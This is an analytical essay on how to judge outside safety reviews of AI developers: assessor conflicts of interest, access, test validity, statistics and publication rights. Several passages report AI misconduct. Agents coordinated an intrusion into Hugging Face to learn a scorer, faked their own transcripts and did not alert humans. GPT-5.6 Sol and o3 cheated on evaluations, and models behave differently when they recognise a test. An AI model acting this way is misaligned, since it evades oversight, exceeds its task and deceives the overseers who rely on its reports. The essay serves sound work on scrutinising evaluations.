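Goodfire, another of OpenAI's four assessors, has shareholders who expect a return. SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) reported that it raised $150 million in February at a valuation of $1.25 billion. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese news report relaying The Information's reporting, says that a senior OpenAI manager proposed in the summer to buy Goodfire for more than $5 billion or make another commercial deal. OpenAI was investigating safety incidents at the time and wanted Goodfire's technology to better understand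 its own models.

The two sides did not agree on a sale. Goodfire's managers reportedly thought the company could be worth more if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers. IT之家 did not report any comment from OpenAI on the bid.

OpenAI's reported bid for Goodfire, at four times the company's last valuation, could make Goodfire lenient when it reviews OpenAI, particularly if OpenAI might bid again. Goodfire's refusal is some evidence of independence, but its reason for refusing means that developers are its customers, and embarrassing one of them may put off the others. Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025, which could bias Goodfire against OpenAI. But that sum is tiny beside the reported bid, so leniency is the likelier problem. These ties don't mean that OpenAI chose soft reviewers, and even thezvi, who criticises the programme's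 terms, calls all four assessors good picks.

### Do non-profit evaluators share a bias?

Evaluators that refuse fees can still be criticized for their other ties. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum belong to a small network in which billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among all three. Much of the money comes from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in existential risk. He names Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, who was earlier a founding adviser at Transluce, and Page Hedley, the head of the evaluator Guidelight, who has worked for OpenAI and for a charity in the movement.

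Bak-Coleman acknowledges exceptions, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, and says his map of the connections is incomplete. He expects people to reply that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares, and he answers that the structure is the problem, whatever the individuals intend. He applies METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". He then asks how people would feel if investors in oil companies funded the charities that paid for an evaluator of those companies.

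He shows that the connections exist, but not that they have changed any finding. It helps to ask what bias each would produce.

Donors with stakes in AI companies would favour leniency, especially towards the companies they own. If they strongly influence METR, we would expect it to treat Anthropic more gently than OpenAI. A rough test of this may come soon, because METR has reported on the break-in by OpenAI's agents and, by October, was investigating incidents in which Anthropic's models got into outside systems. If the facts turn out to be similar, a much milder report on Anthropic would support the critics. METR and Redwood Research have already reported unfavourable findings about OpenAI's monitoring, which is evidence against general leniency towards the industry but not against leniency towards Anthropic.

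The movement of staff could work either way. A former employee may go easy on old colleagues, or may have left in anger.

The shared outlook probably biases evaluators towards alarm. An evaluator whose donors fear catastrophe would weaken the case for its own funding if it kept finding that AI was harmless. The comparison with oil is therefore only partly fair. A closer parallel would be an environmental group whose donors own oil shares. It would probably be hard on the industry in general and perhaps less hard on the donors' own companies.

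The same outlook can help developers by narrowing what evaluators examine. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk, including social harms such as addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm. Evaluators who care mainly about catastrophe may never examine these harms. OpenAI says its first four assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Reports that a model is frighteningly capable may also help to sell it.

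Shared training and beliefs also make reviewers' mistakes less independent. If four reviewers each miss a failure 40% of the time for unrelated reasons, all four will miss it less than 3% of the time. That rises to 40% if they all miss it for the same reason, and three of the four reports then add nothing. This seems to be the most serious consequence of Bak-Coleman's objection, and it would hold even if no donor had ever influenced a result.

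Readers can partly correct for a reviewer's bias by asking whether its verdict goes against its interests or outlook. A statement from METR that a catastrophic risk is small deserves more weight than the same statement from Accenture. If Accenture reported a serious flaw in Claude, the report would deserve particular attention because it would hurt Accenture's own business.

### Pooled funds, assignment, cooling-off and disclosure

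Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, run by an independent non-profit, that would select and pay the assessors. A company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million by their 2025 estimate. This would largely remove an assessor's hope of repeat business from a single client and make it much harder for a developer to shop for a lenient assessor.

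Koivula and Tlaie's proposal has weak points. It would let the Frontier Model Forum start the fund, which would give the developers' own industry body a part in designing it. The amounts also look small beside the average of at least $200 million a year that Anthropic and Accenture each now plan to spend, although that money is for building capacity and not only for reviews. If contributions are voluntary, a company that dislikes the results can stop paying. Government money would avoid that, but it would make reviewers answer to politicians. Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy non-profit Fathom, told CNBC that government oversight is needed because evaluators who rely on developers for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff".

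Changing who pays achieves little if the developer still chooses the reviewer. Pure random assignment would work badly for AI because it might send a biology specialist to examine monitoring software. A third party could instead choose among qualified reviewers and let the developer object only on stated grounds, such as security. The reviewer would still need the developer's cooperation, which only a legal duty could guarantee. Koivula and Tlaie would also rotate assessors after a set period. Rotation keeps assessors from becoming too comfortable with the developer, but each new team has to learn the developer's systems.

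Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and audit roles, in both directions. This would address the conflict of interest of a reviewer who hopes for a job at the developer, but it would also keep some of the most knowledgeable people out of a field already short of them. A milder rule might bar people only from reviewing their former employer, but with so few employers, even that would worsen the shortage.

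Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and reviewers can begin without waiting for a fund or a law. Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of financial relationships to be mandatory, and they want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. The cases of 2026 suggest that listing fees would not be enough. Disclosure should also cover joint business, shareholdings and recent offers to buy the reviewer, and the developer should say which other reviewers it approached. Disclosure helps readers judge the direction of a bias, though it doesn't remove it. In Goodfire's case, readers learned of the reported bid from journalists, after the talks had failed.

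## What the reviewer could see, and for how long

Even a reviewer with no ties to the developer can find failures only in the material they get to examine. In the earlier formula, d is the probability of finding a real failure, and the reviewer's access and time both limit it.

### Why prompting the model isn't enough

Casper, Kolt and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that reviewers need more than black-box access, which lets them send a model prompts and read its replies. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the values it computes while processing a text), and lets the reviewer train it further. Outside-the-box access gives the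 reviewer information about how the developer built and uses the model, through code, training data, documentation and internal test results.

Black-box tests can reveal failures but can't prove that a model has none. Suppose a reviewer sends 3,000 prompts of one kind and sees no failure. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true failure rate on such prompts could still be as high as one in 1,000, so a model that answers a million of them could fail about 1,000 times. Prompts of a kind the reviewer didn't think of could fail much more often. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the tests can correct the model's behaviour on them without fixing the underlying flaw.

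With access to the internals, a reviewer can calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a bad answer, instead of guessing. They can also retrain the model on a few harmful examples and see whether an ability that safety training seemed to remove comes back. Sometimes the internals provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of checking whether a model panders to users' politics. From outside, the reviewer can only collect answers and look for differences. If nothing in the model's activations distinguishes a conservative user from a liberal one, the model is unlikely to treat them differently.

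*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it shows how the actual system behaves and carries fewer risks than deeper access. This argument works well for claims about a released product, since a reviewer who studied only the weights would miss the filters around the model. But it depends on the model behaving the same way in tests as in use. Apollo Research wants white-box access partly because newer models can recognise tests. Three of its staff were among Casper's co-authors, so Apollo's case for white-box access isn't independent of the one in Casper's paper. That paper also acknowledges that methods for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect, so white-box access doesn't make a review conclusive.

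### What each kind of access helps to rule out

Brundage and colleagues list 37 types of material that a reviewer could use, from the model's public interface to board minutes and casual conversations with employees. The table groups the most relevant ones into eight types.

| Access | What a clean result helps to rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Failures that ordinary use or simple attacks would reveal | Rare failures, and anything that happened before release |
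| Version without refusals or filters | A dangerous ability that refusals were hiding | Whether the released version's safeguards work |
| Raw reasoning text | Misbehaviour that the model plans openly | Motives that the model doesn't write down |
| Model internals, with the right to retrain | Dormant abilities that a little retraining would restore | Anything that current methods can't interpret |
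| Training data and checkpoints | Rewards for deception, and bad behaviour that vanished before the final version | Behaviour that appears only in use |
| Logs of internal use | Misbehaviour in the sessions examined | Sessions that nobody logged or sampled, and altered logs |
| Governance records | A release that skipped the company's own procedure | Decisions that nobody wrote down |
| Private talks with staff | Known problems that are missing from the documents | Problems that staff don't know about or won't discuss |

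The second row matters for any claim about what a model can do. When a model refuses a dangerous task with its safeguards on, the reviewer can't tell whether it could have done the task. Brundage and colleagues therefore want reviewers to have versions with minimal safeguards, so they can see how bad things could get if the safeguards failed.

Employees can direct a reviewer to problems that no document mentions. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that they "help you find your blind spots". An engineer may know which test nobody trusts, or which team has an exemption from monitoring. Staff will probably speak less freely if the company chooses who may talk, or learns who did. If an OpenAI employee whom the company hasn't approved in advance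 contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says the assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

A reviewer who has access only to the models a company has declared won't find any it has left out. Brundage and colleagues suggest compute accounting, in which the reviewer compares records of computing power with the declared training runs. They warn that this is technically hard, and that reviews at their lower assurance levels will probably have to trust the company's declaration.

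### Reading a report for access

A reader can go down the table and mark each item the claim requires as granted, refused or unmentioned. The safest assumption is that the reviewer didn't have the unmentioned items, so they don't support a favourable verdict. An omission isn't evidence that the company hid anything, since the reviewer may never have asked for the item.

If a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues say auditors should draw an adverse inference, meaning they should count the refusal against the company. They cite standards for financial audits as a precedent. A reader can also count a refusal against the company if the withheld item was important to the claim and the company's reason was weak.

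Announcements are a poor source for judging what a reviewer could see. OpenAI's announcement of its four outside assessments, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, promises "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. The list that follows includes checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, but doesn't specify which assessor gets what. Mother Jones similarly complains that nobody has defined the "deep access" Goodfire is supposed to have.

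The reader should next check how much work went into the review, which can be roughly measured by multiplying the number of people by the number of days. Six people working full time for four months, as Apollo plans at OpenAI, could put in about 500 person-days, compared with 18 for three people over six days. The reader should also check when the material arrived, because a reviewer who receives the main dataset on the last afternoon can't do much with it.

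More people and time don't guarantee that reviewers will cover a large company well. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported in October 2026 that the six researchers would have work laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they would spend most of their capacity keeping up with the documents. He is probably right about judging the whole company, but six people with this access might be plenty to check a narrow claim, such as that a particular monitor covers all coding agents.

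Finally, the reader should find out who chose the logs that the reviewer saw. If the developer chose them, the reviewer can describe what they contain but can't say how common any problem in them is, and finding no problems is very weak evidence that problems are rare. A random sample that the reviewer drew is much better, and so is a set chosen by a simple search rule that the reviewer can check for gaps.

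### The Hugging Face investigation

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is a good case to practise on because METR published an unusually full account of its access. Press reports differ about who was on the team. According to the report, the team was Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was working under contract to METR. The investigation was separate from that summer's pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring.

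The team first planned to spend two days at OpenAI, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. OpenAI invited them back for 5–6 August and again for 15–16 August, making six days in all. They did some of the writing elsewhere.

OpenAI gave the researchers a copy of the agents' message board and, eventually, about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and raw reasoning. The researchers also spoke to nine OpenAI staff in some depth. OpenAI let them use the model GPT-5.6 Sol for free to analyse the material, and they estimate they used about $400,000 worth.

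The reviewers couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves, although they could ask for more data. They also couldn't query the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That explanation is reasonable, but without access the reviewers couldn't test whether the model would behave the same way again.

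OpenAI also chose the dates the review would cover, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its planned fixes were adequate. It also excluded the agents' continuing intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

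For the first two visits, the team worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how complete this set was, they drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they could find the agent behind only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

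On the third visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, which it had found with a simple search for agents in the test that had used the board. The researchers already had some of them. They repeated their check on the enlarged set and traced 99 of 100 random messages to agents in it, though six of those matches were less direct. They discovered only then that some agents had faked parts of their own transcripts to make it look as though they had run different commands. At least 96 transcripts contained such fakes, which an earlier search for deception had missed. If the investigation had ended after two days or even four, the public might not have learned about the fakes.

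OpenAI had given the agents hacking tasks from a test called ExploitGym, whose creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be hacked in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave each other messages in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. The researchers found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

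**AI agents as readers.** Transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A person reading at normal speed needs roughly 50 hours per million tokens, so the three researchers could have read only a few transcripts in full in six days. They gave most of the reading to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol and checked selected passages by hand. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

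METR reports that one of its AI readers missed a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The readers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. When one of those agents submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent label, the AI that summarised the episode didn't make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents, and METR says it can't rule out that its AI readers lied.

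These drawbacks weaken some findings much more than others. The researchers could read the messages in which agents organised the attack, so there is little doubt that it happened broadly as they describe. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is weaker, because the AI readers may have overlooked or played down evidence of deception. The researchers also ran out of time to read much of the output from several of their automated searches, including one for agents evading security checks.

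Mother Jones describes METR's review as "not exactly a complete study", and METR never claimed that it was. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months. The review was genuine on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, because the team had a good chance of exposing a false account and reported much that embarrassed OpenAI. It does not support claims about OpenAI's safeguards or repairs, which the team had agreed not to examine.

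### Secrecy and security as reasons for limits

Developers have serious reasons to limit access. If someone stole a model's weights, the company couldn't get them back, and the thief could remove the safeguards. Source code and training methods are valuable to rivals, and a reviewer who works for several developers could unintentionally pass one company's ideas to another. Brundage and colleagues note that privacy law limits access to some datasets and that export controls may restrict what foreign nationals can see. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be a bigger risk than auditors, because developers regularly try to hire each other's researchers.

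Developers can address most of these concerns without denying the reviewer access. The reviewer can run tests on the model's internals remotely while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Or the reviewer can write the tests using a mock version of the model, and the developer can run them on the real one. Neither method is fully secure, because an attacker could reconstruct the weights from some internal measurements. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute to try a system that uses special hardware to protect both the developer's and the reviewer's secrets, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use.

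The simpler option is to bring the reviewer to the material. In mergers, a small team often studies the other company's secrets in a "clean room" and stays out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency examine nuclear facilities on site. Reuters reported that the two researchers in the pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. Contracts can add penalties for leaks.

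Reading rooms have drawbacks for the reviewer. After its visit to OpenAI, the Hugging Face team could no longer check some details against the transcripts. METR's report describes an agent that other agents had pressed to sacrifice its own task for an experiment, but the reviewers couldn't confirm that it had done so. A company that supplies the laptop and the escort may also learn what the reviewer is looking for. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators also have secrets, such as test questions that the developer must not see in advance. Brundage and colleagues would therefore prevent the developer from watching or influencing the tests.

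When a developer cites secrecy, the reader should ask whether it justifies keeping the material from the reviewer or only from the public. A trade secret is usually a reason not to publish. Apollo Research argues that an independent reviewer can examine sensitive material and report only the conclusion. Customer privacy is a good reason to withhold users' conversations, but a much weaker one for withholding records of agents in an internal test. A general appeal to security has become less convincing since Anthropic gave six outsiders access close to that of its own staff. It is too early to know whether that arrangement will cause leaks, but a developer that refuses anything similar should be able to say how its situation differs.

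## Whether the tests could have found the failure

Even an independent reviewer with good access can run tests that would miss a dangerous capability. Suppose a developer claims that its model can't carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, and the reviewer reports that the model failed every task. The claim may be true, but the model could also have failed because the reviewer gave it poor tools, set tasks that have little to do with real attacks, or stopped after a few attempts. The model may also have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed.

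Government institutes have started to publish advice on avoiding these mistakes. The most useful document is *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed it in 2026.

### Eliciting what the model can do

Elicitation means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can. A low score is evidence that the model lacks an ability only if the tester tried hard to get a high one. The Network lists settings that can change the same model's score, such as the wording of the prompt, the amount of reasoning and the number of attempts.

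The number of attempts can greatly affect a test's result. A model that solves a task one time in ten will usually fail a single trial, but it has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. An attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked needs only one success, so the 65% figure is the relevant one for a claim about attacks.

Testers can also make a model look more capable than it is. If they adjust the prompt until the model does well on certain questions, they may only have found a prompt that suits those questions. The Network recommends splitting the questions into three sets: two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% of the total for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. It calls mixing these sets "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. When a review claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, this mistake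 is less harmful than weak elicitation because it exaggerates the danger.

Drawing out a model's full abilities takes time, which reviewers often don't have. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine Astra before its release but received four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio disclosed the shortened time and narrowed its assessment, so readers can give the result less weight. Without the disclosure, they couldn't tell a low score after four days from one after 20.

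Readers can sometimes spot weak elicitation by comparing the reviewer's score with the developer's on the same test. If the reviewer's score is much lower, the reviewer may have used worse settings, or a provider may have served a degraded version of the model. The Network advises reviewers to investigate such gaps before running the full test.

### Tests that measure something else

A test has construct validity if it measures what the reviewer says it measures. The Network warns that testers are tempted to measure whatever a computer can easily mark. A multiple-choice biology exam is easy to mark, for example, but a high score doesn't prove that the model could help a novice in a laboratory. To test that, a reviewer would have to compare novices who use the model with novices who don't.

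The same problem affects METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argued in January 2026 that the measure has little to do with real work. It quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work: a computer can score every task, none involves other agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a similar complaint and says that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI doing much worse on real research.

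METR has since broadened its tests. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results from METR's newer tasks. These include much longer and more open-ended work, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. This supports the critics' view that success on tasks a computer can mark doesn't fully carry over to tasks that need judgment.

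These criticisms mostly suggest that tests overstate what models can do. If the safety claim is that a model lacks a dangerous ability, that error is on the cautious side. But artificial tests can also understate the danger, because a real attacker could step in whenever the model got stuck. A reader therefore needs to know how a test differs from the real situation, and whether each difference would make the model seem more or less dangerous.

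Comparing models with people adds uncertainty. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) points out that METR uses the average time of successful human attempts and treats it as exact. Including failed human attempts raised the time horizons by 28–47%, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. This is one blogger's reanalysis, and AI wrote practically all the code, but the code is public. If the result is right, METR's trend is more reliable than its time horizon for any one model.

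### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make a test of behaviour misleading however many trials the reviewer runs. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves in 5% of cases where it doesn't suspect a test. It will misbehave in 1% of tests, but in 5% of ordinary use if it never suspects a test there.

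*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, a June 2026 study of 37 open models, found that signs of test awareness persisted after the researchers rewrote the prompts, so the models were not just reacting to the format. The researchers could also strengthen or weaken these signs by altering the models' internal activations. A reviewer with access to a model's activations could use this method to check whether the model behaves worse when it is less aware of being tested.

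The kind of test a model thinks it is taking also matters. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reports that models are more likely to comply with a request if they take it for a test of their capabilities. Awareness of being tested can therefore make a model look either more or less dangerous. The paper recommends that evaluators report the different kinds of awareness separately, since a single rate could combine opposite effects.

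Reviewers usually check whether a model is aware of being tested by looking for remarks about it in the model's reasoning. The Network warns that a model may be aware without writing it down. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to search the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance and judged such underperformance unlikely. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. The checklist was a sensible addition, but its value depends on OpenAI's honesty.

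Experts disagree about how serious the problem already is. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by NPR, thinks evaluators are losing the ability to test how models behave when they believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is "pretty strong evidence" that current systems don't game their tasks to pursue a very long-term goal. Both could be right, because Mallen is talking about one especially dangerous motive and Selsam about testing in general. Records of real use are often better evidence of a model's behaviour than artificial tests, because the model has less reason to suspect it is being tested.

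### What 300 clean trials can rule out

Even if a model treats tests exactly like ordinary use, rare failures can escape a clean run of trials, as in the earlier example of 3,000 prompts. A short calculation gives the limit. If the model fails with probability p in each trial, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

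(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When n is large, the solution is close to 3/n, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p.

After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. The true rate could be much lower, or zero, but the reviewer hasn't ruled out 10,000 failures in a million uses.

| Independent trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
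|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

Real trials are seldom independent. A reviewer might reach 300 by running ten prompts 30 times each. If a model that handles a prompt well once nearly always handles it well again, the reviewer has really done only about ten trials, and the bound is about 26%. In less extreme cases, statisticians use an approximate correction:

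effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here m is the number of runs per prompt and r is the correlation between runs of the same prompt. With m = 30 and r = 0.5, the 300 trials provide about as much information as 19 independent trials, which gives a bound of about 14%. A report should therefore give the number of different prompts as well as the total number of runs.

Trials are also seldom representative of real use. Suppose a model fails half the time in an unusual situation that makes up 1% of its use. A million uses would then include 5,000 failures, but a reviewer who never tested that situation would see none. Evaluation awareness also makes trials less representative. If the model recognised 240 of the 300 trials as tests, only the other 60 would be evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and the bound would rise to about 5%.

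A safety review can miss a rare failure that an attacker could find by trying more times. If a safeguard fails 0.5% of the time, a reviewer who runs 300 independent trials has a 22% chance of seeing no failures. An attacker who makes 500 such attempts has about a 92% chance of getting through at least once.

Small samples also make it hard to compare models. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's AI safety institute, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87% might be no better. A four-point gain on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a new model is safer. NIST, the US standards institute, has demonstrated a more elaborate statistical method on 22 frontier models. It often measures the uncertainty more precisely, but it can't show how a model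 would behave in situations that nobody tested.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

A model can also spoil a test by exploiting how the reviewer scores it. In 2025, METR found that OpenAI's o3 did this in about 1–2% of test cases over three weeks, according to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest*. In one timed task, o3 made its program appear much faster than it was. At that rate, a reviewer can usually examine the cases individually and still get a usable score.

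With GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the problem was too large for that. OpenAI also gave METR a guide to setting up Codex, its software for running the model as an agent. METR began to measure the model's time horizon on its usual suite of software tasks. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate doesn't depend only on the model.

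If reviewers score these attempts as failures, the model gets no credit for tasks it might have solved honestly, but if they score them as successes, it gets credit for tasks it may have been unable to solve. METR calculated the time horizon under three scoring rules.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
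| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The middle interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. It is so wide because discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The estimate comes from a curve that relates a model's success rate to task length, and the time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. When a model appears to succeed at nearly all the longest tasks, the crossing point lies beyond them, and small changes in the scores can move it a long way.

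METR's suite was already near the limit of what it could measure. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR then also had to choose how to score cheating, and more data collected under the same conditions would not have settled that choice.

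METR declined to call any of the three numbers a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion is plausible, but it is METR's informed judgment, based partly on the developer's own evidence, and the time-horizon test did not establish it.

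METR also found some reassurance in the model's misbehaviour. The cheating was fairly overt and OpenAI had detected and reported other incidents, and METR thought this suggested that OpenAI would notice more dangerous tendencies too. But a model with more dangerous aims would have more reason to hide them. METR acknowledges a version of this problem, saying it could become more concerned if future models misbehave much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. It doesn't believe that a traditional test before release can settle the question.

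METR's inconclusive result is a good sign that its review was genuine. METR could have followed its usual method and published a reassuring figure. Its standard scoring rule gave 11.3 hours, below the 16 hours or more that, according to The Decoder, METR had measured for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Instead, METR showed how much the result depended on the scoring, in a text that OpenAI had to approve. A review meant to shield the company would probably have stopped at the reassuring figure. When a reviewer publishes a failed measurement, readers have some reason to trust its successful ones.

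A favourable verdict is also stronger evidence when the reviewers are willing to report "we can't tell", because some false claims that would otherwise pass are then judged inconclusive. OpenAI also deserves some credit for acknowledging in its system card "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" (quoted in Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*).

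But an inconclusive result is not evidence that the model is safe, and a timid reviewer could use one to avoid giving a bad verdict. It helps to check whether the reviewer explains what went wrong and publishes the conflicting numbers, as METR did.

### What a report must disclose about its tests

An outsider can't judge a test from its score alone. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, documents common gaps in what developers report. They may claim a model scores "above human average" without saying which humans, or give no human comparison at all. They may also report results only for a model with its safeguards on, which can hide a dangerous ability.

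The Network and ISED recommend publishing much of what a reader would need. For a claim about a dangerous ability, the report should include at least the following:

- The exact model version, the prompts and tools, the reasoning setting, and whether the safeguards were on.
- The number of different tasks and the number of runs on each, with confidence intervals. "No failures" means little without these numbers.
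- The effort spent on elicitation, including the time, the budget, the settings that the testers tried and rejected, and whether they kept the final questions separate.
- The human baseline, if there is one: who the people were, how many took part, how long they had, and how the testers treated people who failed.
- The threshold for concern, with evidence that the reviewer set it before seeing the results. The Network recommends preregistration, in which evaluators agree on the experiments and even draft the report before they start work with the model.
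- Failed and discarded attempts, including broken runs, refusals, suspected cheating and remarks by the model about being in a test.

The last two items are the easiest to overlook. A reviewer who sets the threshold after seeing a score of 48% can choose 50% so that the model passes. A reviewer who discards runs without counting them can remove the failures the review was supposed to find. If AI graded the answers, the report should also include how often people checked the grades, because a grader that consistently mistakes one kind of answer for another can change the overall result.

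Some secrecy is reasonable. ISED advises evaluators not to publish dangerous technical questions, methods for defeating safeguards, or test questions that developers could later use in training. A reviewer can still describe how it made and checked the questions, and perhaps give harmless examples. These reasons for secrecy hardly apply to the number of runs, the confidence interval or the date the reviewer set the threshold, so a report that omits these deserves less trust than one that withholds the questions.

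Official standards are still incomplete. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced a draft guide in early 2026, acknowledges that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge". The Network's guidance covers tests that a computer can mark, most of which measure capabilities. It leaves out attempts to break safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and tests of agents. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that the Network will address agents next. For now, a reviewer could follow the guidance fully and still have no agreed method for testing the kind of behaviour that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

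## Who controls what is published

A reviewer may need the developer's permission to publish a report. Developers' rights over a report range from correcting a date to stopping publication, and readers can't tell from the word "independent" on the cover which of these rights the developer had.

### From corrections to a veto

The mildest right a developer can have over a review is to read the draft and point out factual errors. This usually improves the report, because the developer's staff know details that an outside reviewer can easily get wrong. It doesn't make a favourable report less credible as long as the reviewer decides which corrections to accept. But a developer might object to the phrase "tried to escape" and prefer "used an unapproved network route", and a reviewer who must accept that wording has lost some control over the conclusion.

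Developers usually also want to remove confidential passages. If the contract lists the permitted grounds, such as security details and trade secrets, a favourable report keeps most of its value. But much depends on who decides whether a passage qualifies, since a trade secret can also be evidence about the risk. In METR's report, for example, OpenAI removed some context about the training and use of the main model behind the Hugging Face break-in. Details of that training would interest rivals, but they would also help outsiders judge whether the next model will behave the same way.

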